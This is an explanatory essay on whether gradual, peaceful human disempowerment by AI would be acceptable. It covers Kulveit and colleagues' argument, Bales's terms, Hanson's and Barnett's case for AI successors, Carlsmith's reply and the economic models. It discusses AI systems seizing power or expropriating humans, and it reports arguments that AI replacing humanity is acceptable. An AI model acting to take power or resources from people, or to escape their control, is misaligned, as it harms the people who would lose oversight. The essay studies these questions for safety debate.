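# Would gradual, peaceful human disempowerment by AI be acceptable?

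## What gradual, peaceful disempowerment means

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothetical process in which humans lose their influence over the economy, culture and government because artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over more and more of the work and decisions. It involves no coup or killing. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that the process could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Others, including the economist Robin Hanson, who has long argued for accepting AI successors, and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, think a peaceful handover to AI could be tolerable or even good.

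Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This can happen gradually, without a plot or a sudden jump in what AI can do. A firm hands its purchasing to an AI system because the system picks suppliers faster and better than its staff. A competitor that keeps managers in charge of every decision loses business, then does the same. A ministry asks an AI system which bills to propose, later how to word them, and eventually what the existing law requires. People get their news through an AI assistant, and some turn to AI for friendship or therapy. Each step may well suit whoever takes it. After enough steps, people still own things, vote and shop, but their choices hardly affect what happens.

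Gradual disempowerment refers to a permanent loss of human power across whole societies. It differs from takeover, the subject of much of the earlier writing on AI risk, in which AI systems actively seize power. It also differs from a small group of people using AI to seize power over everyone else. Research on chatbots uses the word more narrowly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies "situational disempowerment" to individual users whose reliance on AI distorts their view of reality or leads them to value judgments that are not authentically their own.

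### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay as wealthy as before or grow wealthier, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs, although the economy as a whole is rich.

In the relative case, the share of national income paid as wages falls almost to zero, and people live on returns from capital, government transfers or a universal basic income. Output grows quickly, and the economy thrives by the usual statistics. But AI systems control a growing share of resources and make a growing share of decisions, so almost all economic activity might eventually serve purposes that interest no human, such as enormous computations that nobody could follow.

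Government could look just as healthy even as voters and politicians lose influence over high-level decisions. Crime falls, services improve, and citizens still vote, but politicians depend on AI systems to advise them and draft laws, and oversight boards cannot trace how the systems reach their decisions. The surveillance that keeps people safe also lets the state stop a protest before it grows.

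Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture with the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than earlier generations, and they produce remarkable work, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Human culture as a whole might also flourish while becoming marginal. Kulveit and colleagues concede that this is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would have much less power to steer value drift, the change in a society's values over generations, whether or not anyone chose it.

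Absolute disempowerment is easier to recognise as a disaster. AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and producers stop making goods for people because they make up so little of the market. Citizens live under rules they cannot understand without an AI system to explain them. But the boundary between the two degrees is blurred. Kulveit and colleagues also classify as absolutely disempowered a population that, like cattle on an industrial farm, gets food and housing from systems it neither understands nor influences. Such people have what they need to live but no wealth of their own, so they fit neither definition exactly.

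### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

"Influence" covers several things that can exist without one another, and the philosopher Adam Bales has given them separate names. His *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) focuses on AI systems that actively seize power and sets gradual disempowerment aside, but his terms apply to both.

Bales begins with power over other people. One person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. This power doesn't have to disempower anybody. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The team consents, and the coach uses the authority to improve the players' skills, careers and wellbeing, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them.

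Power over others disempowers them when it is illegitimate, which Bales calls domination. He stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but says one plausible factor is whether its holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without responding to those interests. On his definition, the ability to control people is enough, even if nobody uses it. AI systems that ran the police, banks and food supply might therefore dominate people they never coerced.

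People who live comfortably may still be dominated. Allen points to one view on which power over a person is domination unless its holder exercises it for that person's benefit, and another on which it isn't domination if the person does in fact benefit. Bales leans towards the first, stricter view. He thinks someone who benefits from power that another holds for other reasons is still dominated, and that one then has to weigh the harm of domination against the gains. A population that lived well as a by-product of an AI-run economy would be in this position.

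Bales's other two terms concern what people are able to do. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good life for oneself, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding pursuits that seem worthwhile. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. It requires that humans have no such influence by any route, whether through democratic consultation or the whims of a single dictator. A world ruled by one human tyrant would therefore not count, even though almost everybody in it would be powerless.

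Humanity can be disenfranchised without individual people being incapacitated. Bales imagines that humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People on Earth run their own affairs and live full lives, but they have no say over the rest of the galaxy, where nearly everything happens. The arrangement might last because the AI systems have a slight concern for human flourishing, or because humans have weapons destructive enough to make seizing the Earth not worthwhile. In a more familiar version, humans and AI systems would live in one society, with AI exerting most of the control.

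The dispute is about disenfranchisement without incapacitation, in which people have homes, friends, money and time, but humanity no longer decides anything of consequence. Hardly anyone defends a future in which people cannot feed themselves. Most individuals already have almost no influence over the course of civilisation, so the change in any one life might be small. But unlike today, no group of humans, however large or well organised, could alter that course.

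Bales does not say whether this would be bad, or whether disempowerment is always undesirable. He remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society differs from the loss of democratic control. He also notes that some people might deny that humans who keep a flourishing Earth are disempowered at all. He finds it hard to separate whether the word applies from whether the arrangement is bad, since the word fits better the worse one thinks the arrangement is. That moral judgment depends partly on whether the AI systems build something morally desirable in their own part of the galaxy. Once a mixed society existed, AI predominance might be just if the AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people. But it would not follow that people should welcome that society beforehand, while they can still decide whether to create the systems.

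### How a comfortable future could be an existential catastrophe

Standard definitions of "existential catastrophe" cover more than extinction. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts a risk as existential if it could bring an early end to all intelligent life that began on Earth, or could ruin most of that life's "potential for desirable future development" for good. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That potential could be lost through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation remains intact but has "little or no value".

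Both definitions compare the future with what it could have been, not with the present. Bostrom uses the term "flawed realization" for a future in which humanity develops nearly all feasible technology but achieves only a small part of the value within its reach, and can no longer put this right. He estimates that the Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ more human lives of normal length. For the whole region of the universe that humans could reach, one lower bound is 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or about 10³² lives of a century each. If people kept the Earth and nothing of value happened anywhere else, almost all of this potential value would be lost, however pleasant the Earth remained. This calculation uses Bostrom's simplifying assumption that the value of lives adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. According to the entry on dystopias on the EA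 Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, a classical utilitarian might similarly regard even a permanent world in which everybody lived as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries as a dystopia.

The same definitions can also favour AI. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and he sees no reason to suppose that what people have reason to value is limited to the biological species. Greaves (2023) says in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors are intelligent and sentient. Much then depends on whether AI systems are moral patients, beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. One of Bostrom's examples of flawed realization is a very wealthy world where machines without consciousness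 have replaced biological minds, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. Successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place, is far easier to defend if the successors would be conscious.

"Potential" itself needs some care. It cannot simply mean the best future that is still possible, as Greaves shows with the case of a global dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible under that regime, yet its arrival looks like exactly the kind of event the concept exists to pick out. Greaves prefers to work with expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Let V₁ be the expected value of the future before some event and V₂ its expected value afterwards, and let V₀ be the expected value if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. In simplified form, the event is an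 existential catastrophe if

V₁ − V₂ > α(V₁ − V₀),

where α is a large fraction below 1. In other words, the event has to destroy a large part of what painless extinction would destroy.

Two people could agree on every forecast about gradual disempowerment and still put different numbers into this formula. Someone who thinks an AI civilisation would be worthless will put V₂ close to V₀ and call the handover a catastrophe, while someone who thinks it would contain as much that matters as a human-run civilisation will put V₂ close to V₁. Bostrom accepts that his concept of existential catastrophe is partly evaluative in this way. He adds that such catastrophes are not bad by definition, since one might prevent another that would have been worse.

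Disempowerment must also be permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) allow that humans might lose their influence for good while remaining numerous and prosperous, but they insist that delegation alone is not such a loss. People often hand over decisions and keep the means to take them back. On their account, the loss becomes existential only when no realistic way of restoring human influence remains, and even then the label depends on a judgment about which forms of influence matter.

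### An illustration in numbers

People could grow richer and less influential at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that humans and AI-run firms start with equal wealth and that no human owns shares in those firms. If human wealth grows by 3% a year and the firms' wealth by 10%, both after inflation, the human share of all wealth after *t* years is 1.03ᵗ ÷ (1.03ᵗ + 1.10ᵗ).

| Years | Human wealth (start = 1) | AI wealth (start = 1) | Human share of total |
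|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 34% |
| 25 | 2.1 | 10.8 | 16% |
| 50 | 4.4 | 117 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 19.2 | 13,781 | 0.14% |

After 50 years people are about 4.4 times richer and own about 3.6% of the total, although nobody has taken anything from them. The growth rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about ownership. If people held the shares, the faster growth would formally belong to them, although AI systems might still make the decisions.

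The table doesn't show what people could buy with their wealth. Total wealth grows about 61-fold in those 50 years. If the price of land rose at the same pace, human wealth would buy only about 7% as much land as it did at the start, and people who looked rich by most measures might have trouble paying for somewhere to live. So one question is whether people would stay comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues doubt it, because they think institutions have served people largely out of a need for their work. Another question is whether comfort would be enough, even if food and housing stayed cheap and people stayed safe forever. Kulveit and colleagues also hold that losing influence is itself a loss. The answers to the two questions are independent. One person may expect disempowered people to end up poor but see nothing wrong with disempowerment if they didn't, while another may expect them to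 live well and still think they had lost something.

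## 1988 to 2024: the case for accepting AI successors

The idea that humanity should welcome artificial successors is much older than today's AI systems. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would overtake human intelligence and carry on civilisation without humans. He thought of the machines as humanity's children and expected humans to fade away in time. Robin Hanson later adopted this comparison and defended it with arguments from economics and evolution, first in a book about copies of human minds and then for AI in general.

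### Ordinary humans in *The Age of Em*

An em, short for "emulation", is a computer model of a particular person's brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain, record its cells and their connections, and run a model that responds much as the person would. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, supposes that ems become cheap within about a century, and uses standard economics and other social science to work out what their world would be like. A firm could train one em for a job and then copy it a million times. Competition between copies would push wages down to roughly what an em's hardware and energy cost. Humans couldn't live on that, so they would stop earning wages.

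Humans would live on what they own. In the book's chapter on humans, Hanson reasons that the em economy would grow out of things that belong to people, such as land, shares and patents, so people as a group could keep substantial wealth. Their wealth would rise fast, but their share of all wealth would fall. Hanson guesses that the em economy would double every month or so. As an illustration, suppose humans own everything at the start but their wealth doubles only every two months. After a year they would be 64 times richer, but the whole economy would have grown 4,096-fold, so they would own about 1.6% of the total.

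Hanson acknowledges this relative disempowerment in the book's *Introduction* and opening chapters, where he says the change would probably benefit most people materially but leave them with "a far smaller fractional influence on the world". Ems would feel grateful to humans but would not respect them.

People who own little would fare badly. Hanson advises readers to move their assets away from dependence on wages. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he accepts that most people might starve after a sudden shift to an AI economy unless charity supported them. He proposes insurance that would pay out from a global portfolio of AI-related assets if AI suddenly took most jobs.

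Ems could presumably seize what humans own, and Hanson compares humans to retirees to explain why ems would hold back. Workers today don't kill pensioners and take their savings, partly because they know and care about some of them, and partly because this would endanger the legal and financial system that workers also rely on. Ems too would retire, living cheaply at slow speed, once their minds grew too inflexible to compete. An em that helped to rob humans would weaken the institutions that protect its own retirement. Hanson calls a comfortable human retirement "a reasonable hope", but warns that a collapse or revolution among the ems could kill both humans and retired ems.

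Hanson thinks the em era could be over in a year or two of calendar time, although it would feel like millennia to typical ems, which run about a thousand times faster than people. In MIT's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he said something else may happen after that, but "I know not what". The book therefore describes a comfortable disempowerment that lasts a couple of years, and it can't show that a permanent one would be comfortable too.

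The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book on Econlib (2016), argued that even a year or two is too long. He calculated that if each generation of ems had just a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per calendar year would be around 40%. The formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance per generation and n is the number of em generations in a year, so Caplan's figure implies an n of about 100. If ems ran at a thousand times human speed and a generation took 25 subjective years, n would be 40 and the yearly risk about 18%, which is still alarming. But the calculation assumes a constant risk per generation, and institutions might grow more secure with age. Caplan himself doubts that ems would rebel, because he expects employers to copy only the most docile people.

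Hanson offers the book mainly as a forecast, an attempt "to foresee what will be, rather than what should be". In a passage that Caplan quoted on Econlib, he admits that many people would find the outcome lamentable. But he also judges that the em world does well by utilitarian standards, since so many ems would find their lives worth living, and he recommends speeding up some of the brain research that would lead to it. Caplan complained that Hanson simply assumes ems are as human as anyone else, and said that most people mean biological humans when they think of their descendants.

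Much of this may not apply to other kinds of AI. An em remembers a human life, has friends and can look forward to retirement, and Hanson's reasons for expecting restraint rely on these facts. A system built from scratch might use the same courts and banks as people without having ties to anyone or any fear of growing old. Hanson sees ems as "far more 'human' than other kinds of AI". He also expected ems to arrive when other AI was less than halfway to human-level abilities. Instead, systems that learn from data have begun to take over human work, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

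### AI systems as descendants

Hanson made his broader case in 2023, after ChatGPT's success had set off a public argument about whether AI might kill everyone. In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he wrote that AI systems were "still at least decades" from being able to replace people on most job tasks. For some work, that estimate now looks far too slow. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories, though many other businesses have adopted it only gradually. Hanson's advice to deal with the dangers later, once people understand them better, depends on how soon such systems arrive, but his claim that they are our descendants doesn't.

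He starts from natural selection, which favours creatures that help their descendants, even descendants quite unlike themselves. He uses "genes" to mean whatever in a person shapes how that person and later generations behave. For at least ten thousand years, he argues, most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA. Companies want AI to fit into human life, so they give it human tendencies such as friendship, humour and respect for law. AI systems that help to build their own successors will tend to pass these on. He concludes that these systems carry our genes, and that anyone who fights them out of loyalty to the present generation is making "a huge evolutionary mistake".

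Hanson developed the argument in conversations with the AI researcher Katja Grace, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased these conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Hanson argues that people who favour their family or region tend to spread their own genes or ideas, while those who favour their own generation over later ones spread nothing that lasts. He thinks the same is true of favouring biological minds over artificial ones.

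Even if Hanson is right about selection, it doesn't follow that people should want what selection favours. Aaronson told him that only moral reasoning, not evolution, can settle which loyalties to have. Hanson answered that an evolutionary reason might also be a moral reason, but that leaves open what would make it one. He had conceded in the *Introduction* that there is "no guarantee that adaptive behaviors are good for the world". On the same pages he describes the low birth rates of rich countries as the clearest case of behaviour that selection will weed out, but few people with one child or none would conclude from this that they had chosen wrongly.

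How much AI would inherit from humans is also uncertain. Mowshowitz objected that nobody knows how to make AI systems carry human choices forward, and Grace objected that a chatbot can only briefly pretend to care about the things people care about. Grace was most worried about a future in which nothing has any experiences and some process just makes a number go up. Hanson replied that customers who wanted conscious assistants or colleagues would pay for them, and that the easiest way to make a machine seem conscious might be to make it conscious. Grace doubted that buyers would think so far ahead, and suspected that many would prefer a servant with no inner life. This doubt about whether AI would be conscious leaves a serious gap in the argument from descent. Parents can accept a child whose tastes baffle them because the child has a life of its own to enjoy, but an AI system might inherit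 human habits without having such a life.

### Earth people and space people

Hanson uses an analogy with space to argue against the fear of being outnumbered. He thinks it would be absurd to forbid space settlement because space is so much larger than Earth that the settlers' descendants would eventually dominate, and might even come back and kill everyone on Earth. Taking sides might make sense once both groups exist, but today everyone's descendants could still end up in either place, so nobody has an evolutionary reason to favour Earth. He thinks of AI as a similar expansion, into a vast space of possible minds of which human minds fill one small part.

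Mowshowitz did not object to people living in space, but thought it would make some sense to worry if settlers evolved beyond anyone's control, gave up music and art, and returned to dominate the Earth. Grace thought the analogy hid a trade-off, since descendants might gain enormous resources but change so much on the way that we would see nothing of value in them. Hanson answered that people are making AI in their own image. He said AI systems would carry on human disputes, such as Plato against Aristotle and Star Trek against Star Wars, and would feel strongly about them.

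That answer may be right, but it rests on a prediction about AI, and the analogy doesn't support it. Settlers would start with human brains and a human upbringing, and those who stayed behind would still have the Earth, whereas AI systems would start in the same cities and markets as everyone else. Hanson also makes an exception for people who expect their descendants to be badly suited to space, since they would have a reason to object to settlement. Anyone who doubts that AI will carry forward what they care about could claim the same exception.

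### Values that have always drifted

Hanson's most interesting argument is that even if AI doesn't resemble us, future humans won't either. Human cultures vary enormously and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. If that pace increases more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, as Hanson expects, our human descendants will soon hold values that we would find alien. The fear that AI will have the wrong values is then mostly a fear of the future, and people who would accept such values in their descendants but not in AI are holding AI to a stricter standard.

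History gives the argument some support. Hanson notes, for example, that many ancient people would have deplored the decline of ancestral gods, deference to elders and arranged family duty. He thinks such changes came less from moral insight than from people adapting to new conditions. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes the spread of farming similarly. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although hardly anyone would have chosen it for humanity. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition again leads to a world that almost no one would have chosen, though such a future could still turn out well.

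Grace suggested that only surface-level human values have changed, while deeper ones, such as the enjoyment of experience, have stayed much the same. Hanson denied that the ancients cared much about happiness. He also asked how abstract a value may become before it stops being ours. Someone might accept losing a favourite song as long as hip hop survives, losing hip hop as long as music survives, or even losing music if people enjoy something equally skilful and complex. He could find no principle for where to stop. Grace didn't think one was needed, because valuing something already gives a person a reason to preserve it.

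Mowshowitz questioned the history, arguing that an ancient Greek or Egyptian who visited the present would be shocked at first but would soon find much to approve of. He said he would be mostly content with a galaxy full of people who held the values of China in 2000 BC. He thought something about biological humans keeps their values within tolerable limits, and he saw no reason to expect the same of AI. In his conversation with Aaronson, Hanson said that predictions of AI doom depend on believing in the same kind of difference, that artificial minds would drift out of bounds and human minds would not.

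One reason for such an asymmetry is unrelated to biology. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, highlights their point that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. A culture that ruined its own workforce lost out to others. Once AI does the work, this pressure no longer stops a culture from drifting towards values that are bad for people. Past drift is then a poor guide to future drift, because it took place under a constraint that AI would remove.

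### Carlsmith's reply

In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote the most careful reply to Hanson's charge that people who worry about AI are "othering" it, treating it as a hostile out-group merely because it is different. As Carlsmith reconstructs the charge, people fear AI more than future humans because they expect AI to be more violent and to create a future with almost no value. Hanson thinks both expectations are wrong, so he concludes that the extra fear must be prejudice.

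Carlsmith begins by pointing out that many of the people most worried about AI care about the welfare of digital minds and have no objection to their running on silicon. Some differences do justify fear, for example if a neighbour likes to murder people. Liberal tolerance has never extended to everything, and appeals for it usually point to something both sides share, such as sentience or common humanity.

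He then takes the two halves of Hanson's case separately. He finds the argument that AI will be like us thin, because training an AI system to do useful work in a human economy doesn't ensure that it has human-like values. He also objects that Hanson assumes without argument that law and social pressure, which restrain powerful people today, would still work when AI systems held most of the hard power. Hanson expects many competing AI systems to keep one another in check, so the disagreement is partly about whether AI systems would act together.

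Carlsmith grants much more about future humans. He suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by the modern world if they had time to reflect on it. But if Hanson is right, and human values would drift by default until the future was worthless by our lights, then someone who cares about the future would have a reason to steer human values too, and an AI-run future would be no better than before.

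Hanson often points out that we are glad the Greeks didn't decide our values for us. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost any creature, even one that loved suffering, would be glad that nobody had replaced it with one that had different values. The better test is whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad they had left us alone. If argument could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would have had grounds to welcome the change. But Hanson denies that reason drives such changes. He seems committed to saying that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after full reflection, and that we should still copy their restraint and accept a future that would horrify us.

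Carlsmith thinks that steering the future can leave room for moral progress, and he doesn't conclude that the present generation should dictate to later ones. He also distinguishes influencing which people come to exist from brainwashing those who do. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create one person, and someone diverts it to a button that creates another, nobody has had their values taken away. He admits that AI training raises more serious worries about brainwashing, because it reshapes a mind that already exists in some form. He shares Hanson's unease about controlling the values of future people, and thinks that those trying to align AI with human values should feel it too.

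Carlsmith's reply shows that even if values always drift, it doesn't follow that we should accept whatever comes. But it doesn't refute a more modest version of Hanson's point, that anyone who objects to AI because of value drift should say what they would do about drift among humans.

### The price of strict control

Hanson argues that stopping unwanted change could be worse than accepting it. Stopping it for good would require something like a world government that controlled technology and reproduction everywhere. He fears that such a civilisation would never leave the solar system and would slowly decay. He would rather let our descendants spread across perhaps a million galaxies over the next billion years, even though their values will seem very strange to us. He cites nuclear power as a technology that people rejected out of fear and would have been better off with.

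Assadi's analysis offers some support for this worry. He finds only three conditions that might stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or defences so good that a community can ignore its rivals. He thinks losing humanity's potential to competition may count as an existential risk, but warns that attempts to prevent it may fail or create other serious risks.

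But people can slow down without stopping forever. Grace asked why humanity shouldn't delay AI until it has more influence over what follows, and Mowshowitz was willing to accept global governance, despite its dangers, to avoid a disaster. If growth could continue for a billion years, a century's delay would take up one ten-millionth of that time. Hanson doubts that the extra time would help, because people learn about a technology mainly by building it. He also thinks it implausible that anyone could control AI's values indefinitely. Assadi is less sure, and suggests that advanced AI could itself preserve a chosen set of values, since software can correct copying errors and needn't age or die.

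Lantz noticed that Hanson and his opponents both fear that civilisation will get stuck, whether under a regime that forbids change or under AI with worthless goals. Endless uniformity would disappoint Hanson, but he doesn't expect it. He told Mowshowitz that he would regret the creation of AI if the result were worse than a human civilisation that survived for some years and then died out. That is a very low standard, and a future could meet it while losing most of what humanity might have achieved.

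### Hanson's recent view

Hanson's recent work, including his lecture *Cultural Drift* (2026), focuses on what he calls cultural drift. In an interview with Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he argues that humanity has broken the process by which cultures adapt, and that this threatens to end our civilisation. He writes on his blog *Overcoming Bias* that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find new ways to adapt. The subject has become personal for him, and *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes an essay in which he says "I can't stay loyal to my culture".

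He remains open to AI successors. His main condition is in the title of his interview with the podcast The Trajectory, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*. He has said that he is a little more optimistic about cultural drift if human-level AI or ems arrive before the present civilisation falls. Mowshowitz is no less pessimistic than before. His essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats a voluntary handover as the default even if AI systems obey their users, and he thinks humans would probably not survive it for long.

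Hanson's concern about drift fits his older view that rich societies live in a "dreamtime" of habits that cannot last, but it fits less well with his advice to let descendants choose their own values. He now wants to stop later civilisations from discarding cherished parts of today's culture, so he too hopes to influence what they value.

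## 2025 and 2026: would disempowered people stay rich and safe?

Hanson expects humans to keep their property because the institutions that protect it would also protect humans' successors. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions would keep serving people once those institutions could run without them. Their argument has six claims. They use "alignment" to mean how far any system, whether an AI model or a government, gives people what they want.

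### Why institutions serve people today

The first claim is that economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned with people now, although nothing guarantees that they will stay that way. Someone in a rich country can rely on buying coffee, for example, because farmers, shippers and baristas keep a long supply chain going, mostly for their own benefit. People provide most of the demand and most of the work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to workers.

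The second claim is that people keep these systems aligned both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and without trying, because the systems can't run without their work and thought. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders, and even a dictator has to worry that the police might disobey. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence made states more responsive to their citizens. A country that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights.

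David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He argued that even the worst governments have killed only a small fraction of their people. But one of his examples is Cambodia, where roughly a fifth of the population or more died in under four years of Khmer Rouge rule, so being needed can be very weak protection.

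The third claim is that AI would weaken both kinds of alignment. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to others. A calculator needs someone who knows what to calculate, but an AI system may also judge when a calculation is worth doing. Firms can copy it for the price of the computing power, and they pay no payroll taxes on it. People who expect a job to disappear also stop training for it, so human skills may decline before AI takes over the work.

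Economists' standard reply to fears of mass unemployment is that people could always find work at some wage, because both sides could still gain from some trade even if machines did everything better. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but thinks that dealing with human workers might be more trouble than their work is worth, just as employers wouldn't want to hire twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. The wage also might not be enough to live on.

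Oil states offer some evidence of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments living on oil revenue can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and that citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. Duvenaud gives Saudi Arabia as an example, but he also mentions Norway, where an established democracy has so far shared its oil wealth widely. Institutions built in advance can evidently survive when a government depends less on its citizens for revenue. But Norway still needs its people to staff ministries, teach children and defend the country, so it can't show what would happen if a state didn't need them at all.

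The fourth claim is that these systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and its makers know this, but a maker who switches to long educational videos loses their audience. The market would still reward clickbait even if every maker had a perfectly obedient AI system.

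Culture could also begin to develop without people. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models then produced the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues think Sydney did little harm but see it as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily.

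The AI researcher Tom Davidson objected that human tastes would still shape culture as long as people had most of the money. Duvenaud replied on 80,000 Hours that a market for human tastes might well survive, but only as a small niche beside a much larger machine culture that could overwhelm it. The danger to human culture therefore depends heavily on whether people lose their economic power.

### How failure could spread

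The fifth claim is that the influence the economy, the state and culture have on one another can spread harm just as easily as it can correct it. A healthy state might correct a failing economy, or a healthy culture a failing state. But the tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes.

A government could sensibly tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income, so that nobody goes hungry. But citizens would then depend on the state for everything, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Duvenaud expects that people would have the time and motive to campaign constantly for a bigger payment, and that governments would find this intolerable and restrict it. Canadian truckers protested against a vaccine rule by blocking the capital with their vehicles, but he says no one will have big trucks in an automated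 economy.

The sixth claim is that if all these systems drift away from human interests together, people end up disempowered and might eventually be unable to feed themselves. Relative disempowerment could become absolute if a growing AI economy priced people out of land and energy after they had lost the political influence to reserve what they need.

The argument is weakest at this last stage. A government could lose its reason to look after people without gaining a reason to stop. It might keep paying pensions out of habit, law or affection, especially if the economy were so rich that the cost hardly mattered. Kulveit and colleagues also need to assume that competition would put whoever kept paying at a disadvantage.

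### Living on property

Like Hanson, Matthew Barnett compares people in an AI economy to retirees, many of whom live comfortably without wages. People could own land, businesses and shares, and trade these with AI systems for whatever they wanted. Since trade can benefit both sides, AI systems could grow far more powerful without making anyone poorer.

Barnett thinks the law could protect humans from stronger AI systems in the same way that it protects individuals from other people today. Every individual is extremely weak compared with everyone else combined, who could easily rob or kill them. Most people don't live in fear of this because society maintains courts and police to protect them. Barnett also favours giving AI systems legal autonomy, which he thinks would probably benefit people alive today. One reason it might is that AI systems that owned property would have an interest in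 maintaining the courts.

Critics doubt that law would bind those who held the hard power. Chimpanzees and dolphins could not have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their habitats. Barnett's comparison also omits why law protects the weak today. People defend a stranger's rights partly because they want the same rights for themselves, and no individual is vastly more capable than the rest. AI systems might need property law among themselves without needing to include humans in it. European colonists had elaborate property law, but it did little to protect the land of the people they displaced.

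Both sides use the English aristocracy as an example. Barnett argues that aristocrats lost relative power in the industrial revolution without necessarily becoming worse off, and that most other people gained. But Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that the landowners started from a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes fast. Duvenaud believes, with some hedging, that the aristocrats became slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer.

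These readings are partly compatible, since Millidge's point is about power and Barnett's is about living standards. But impoverished aristocrats could still take a job or marry into a family with new money, because the new economy was made up of people like them. Humans in a machine economy might not have those options. Duvenaud also compares future humans to the British monarchy, which kept its titles while Parliament took over decision-making. This example can support either side, because the royal family is still rich and safe.

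Another objection is that AI systems might invest better than people and so end up owning nearly everything. People could in principle buy shares in the same companies and earn the same returns, but they might not get the chance. Duvenaud noted that ordinary investors could not buy shares directly in Anthropic or xAI, because both were private at the time. People also have to live on their returns, whereas an AI-run firm can reinvest nearly all of its profit. If both earned 10% a year and people spent 70% of their return, human wealth would grow by 3% and the firm's by 10%. This is the same gap as in the earlier illustration, even though people and the firm invest equally well.

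Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't go on collecting some small rent forever. But he claims they would be very vulnerable, owning an economy they neither worked in nor understood.

### When land and energy become scarce

A shrinking share of the world's wealth harms people materially only if it affects what they can buy. In the same illustration, suppose that the price of the land and energy people need rises by 5% a year after inflation, while human wealth still grows by 3%. After *t* years, human wealth buys (1.03 ÷ 1.05)ᵗ times as much land and energy as it did at the start. After 50 years, people are about 4.4 times richer, but land and energy cost about 11.5 times as much, so their wealth buys only about 38% as much of them as it did at first. The amount it can buy halves roughly every 36 years.

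How soon people can no longer afford the land and energy they need depends on how much wealth they start with. Someone who could at first buy ten times what they needed would have about 120 years before their wealth fell short. Someone who could buy only twice as much would have 36 years, and someone with just enough would fall short immediately. A rich country could therefore look prosperous on average while its poorer citizens were already being priced out.

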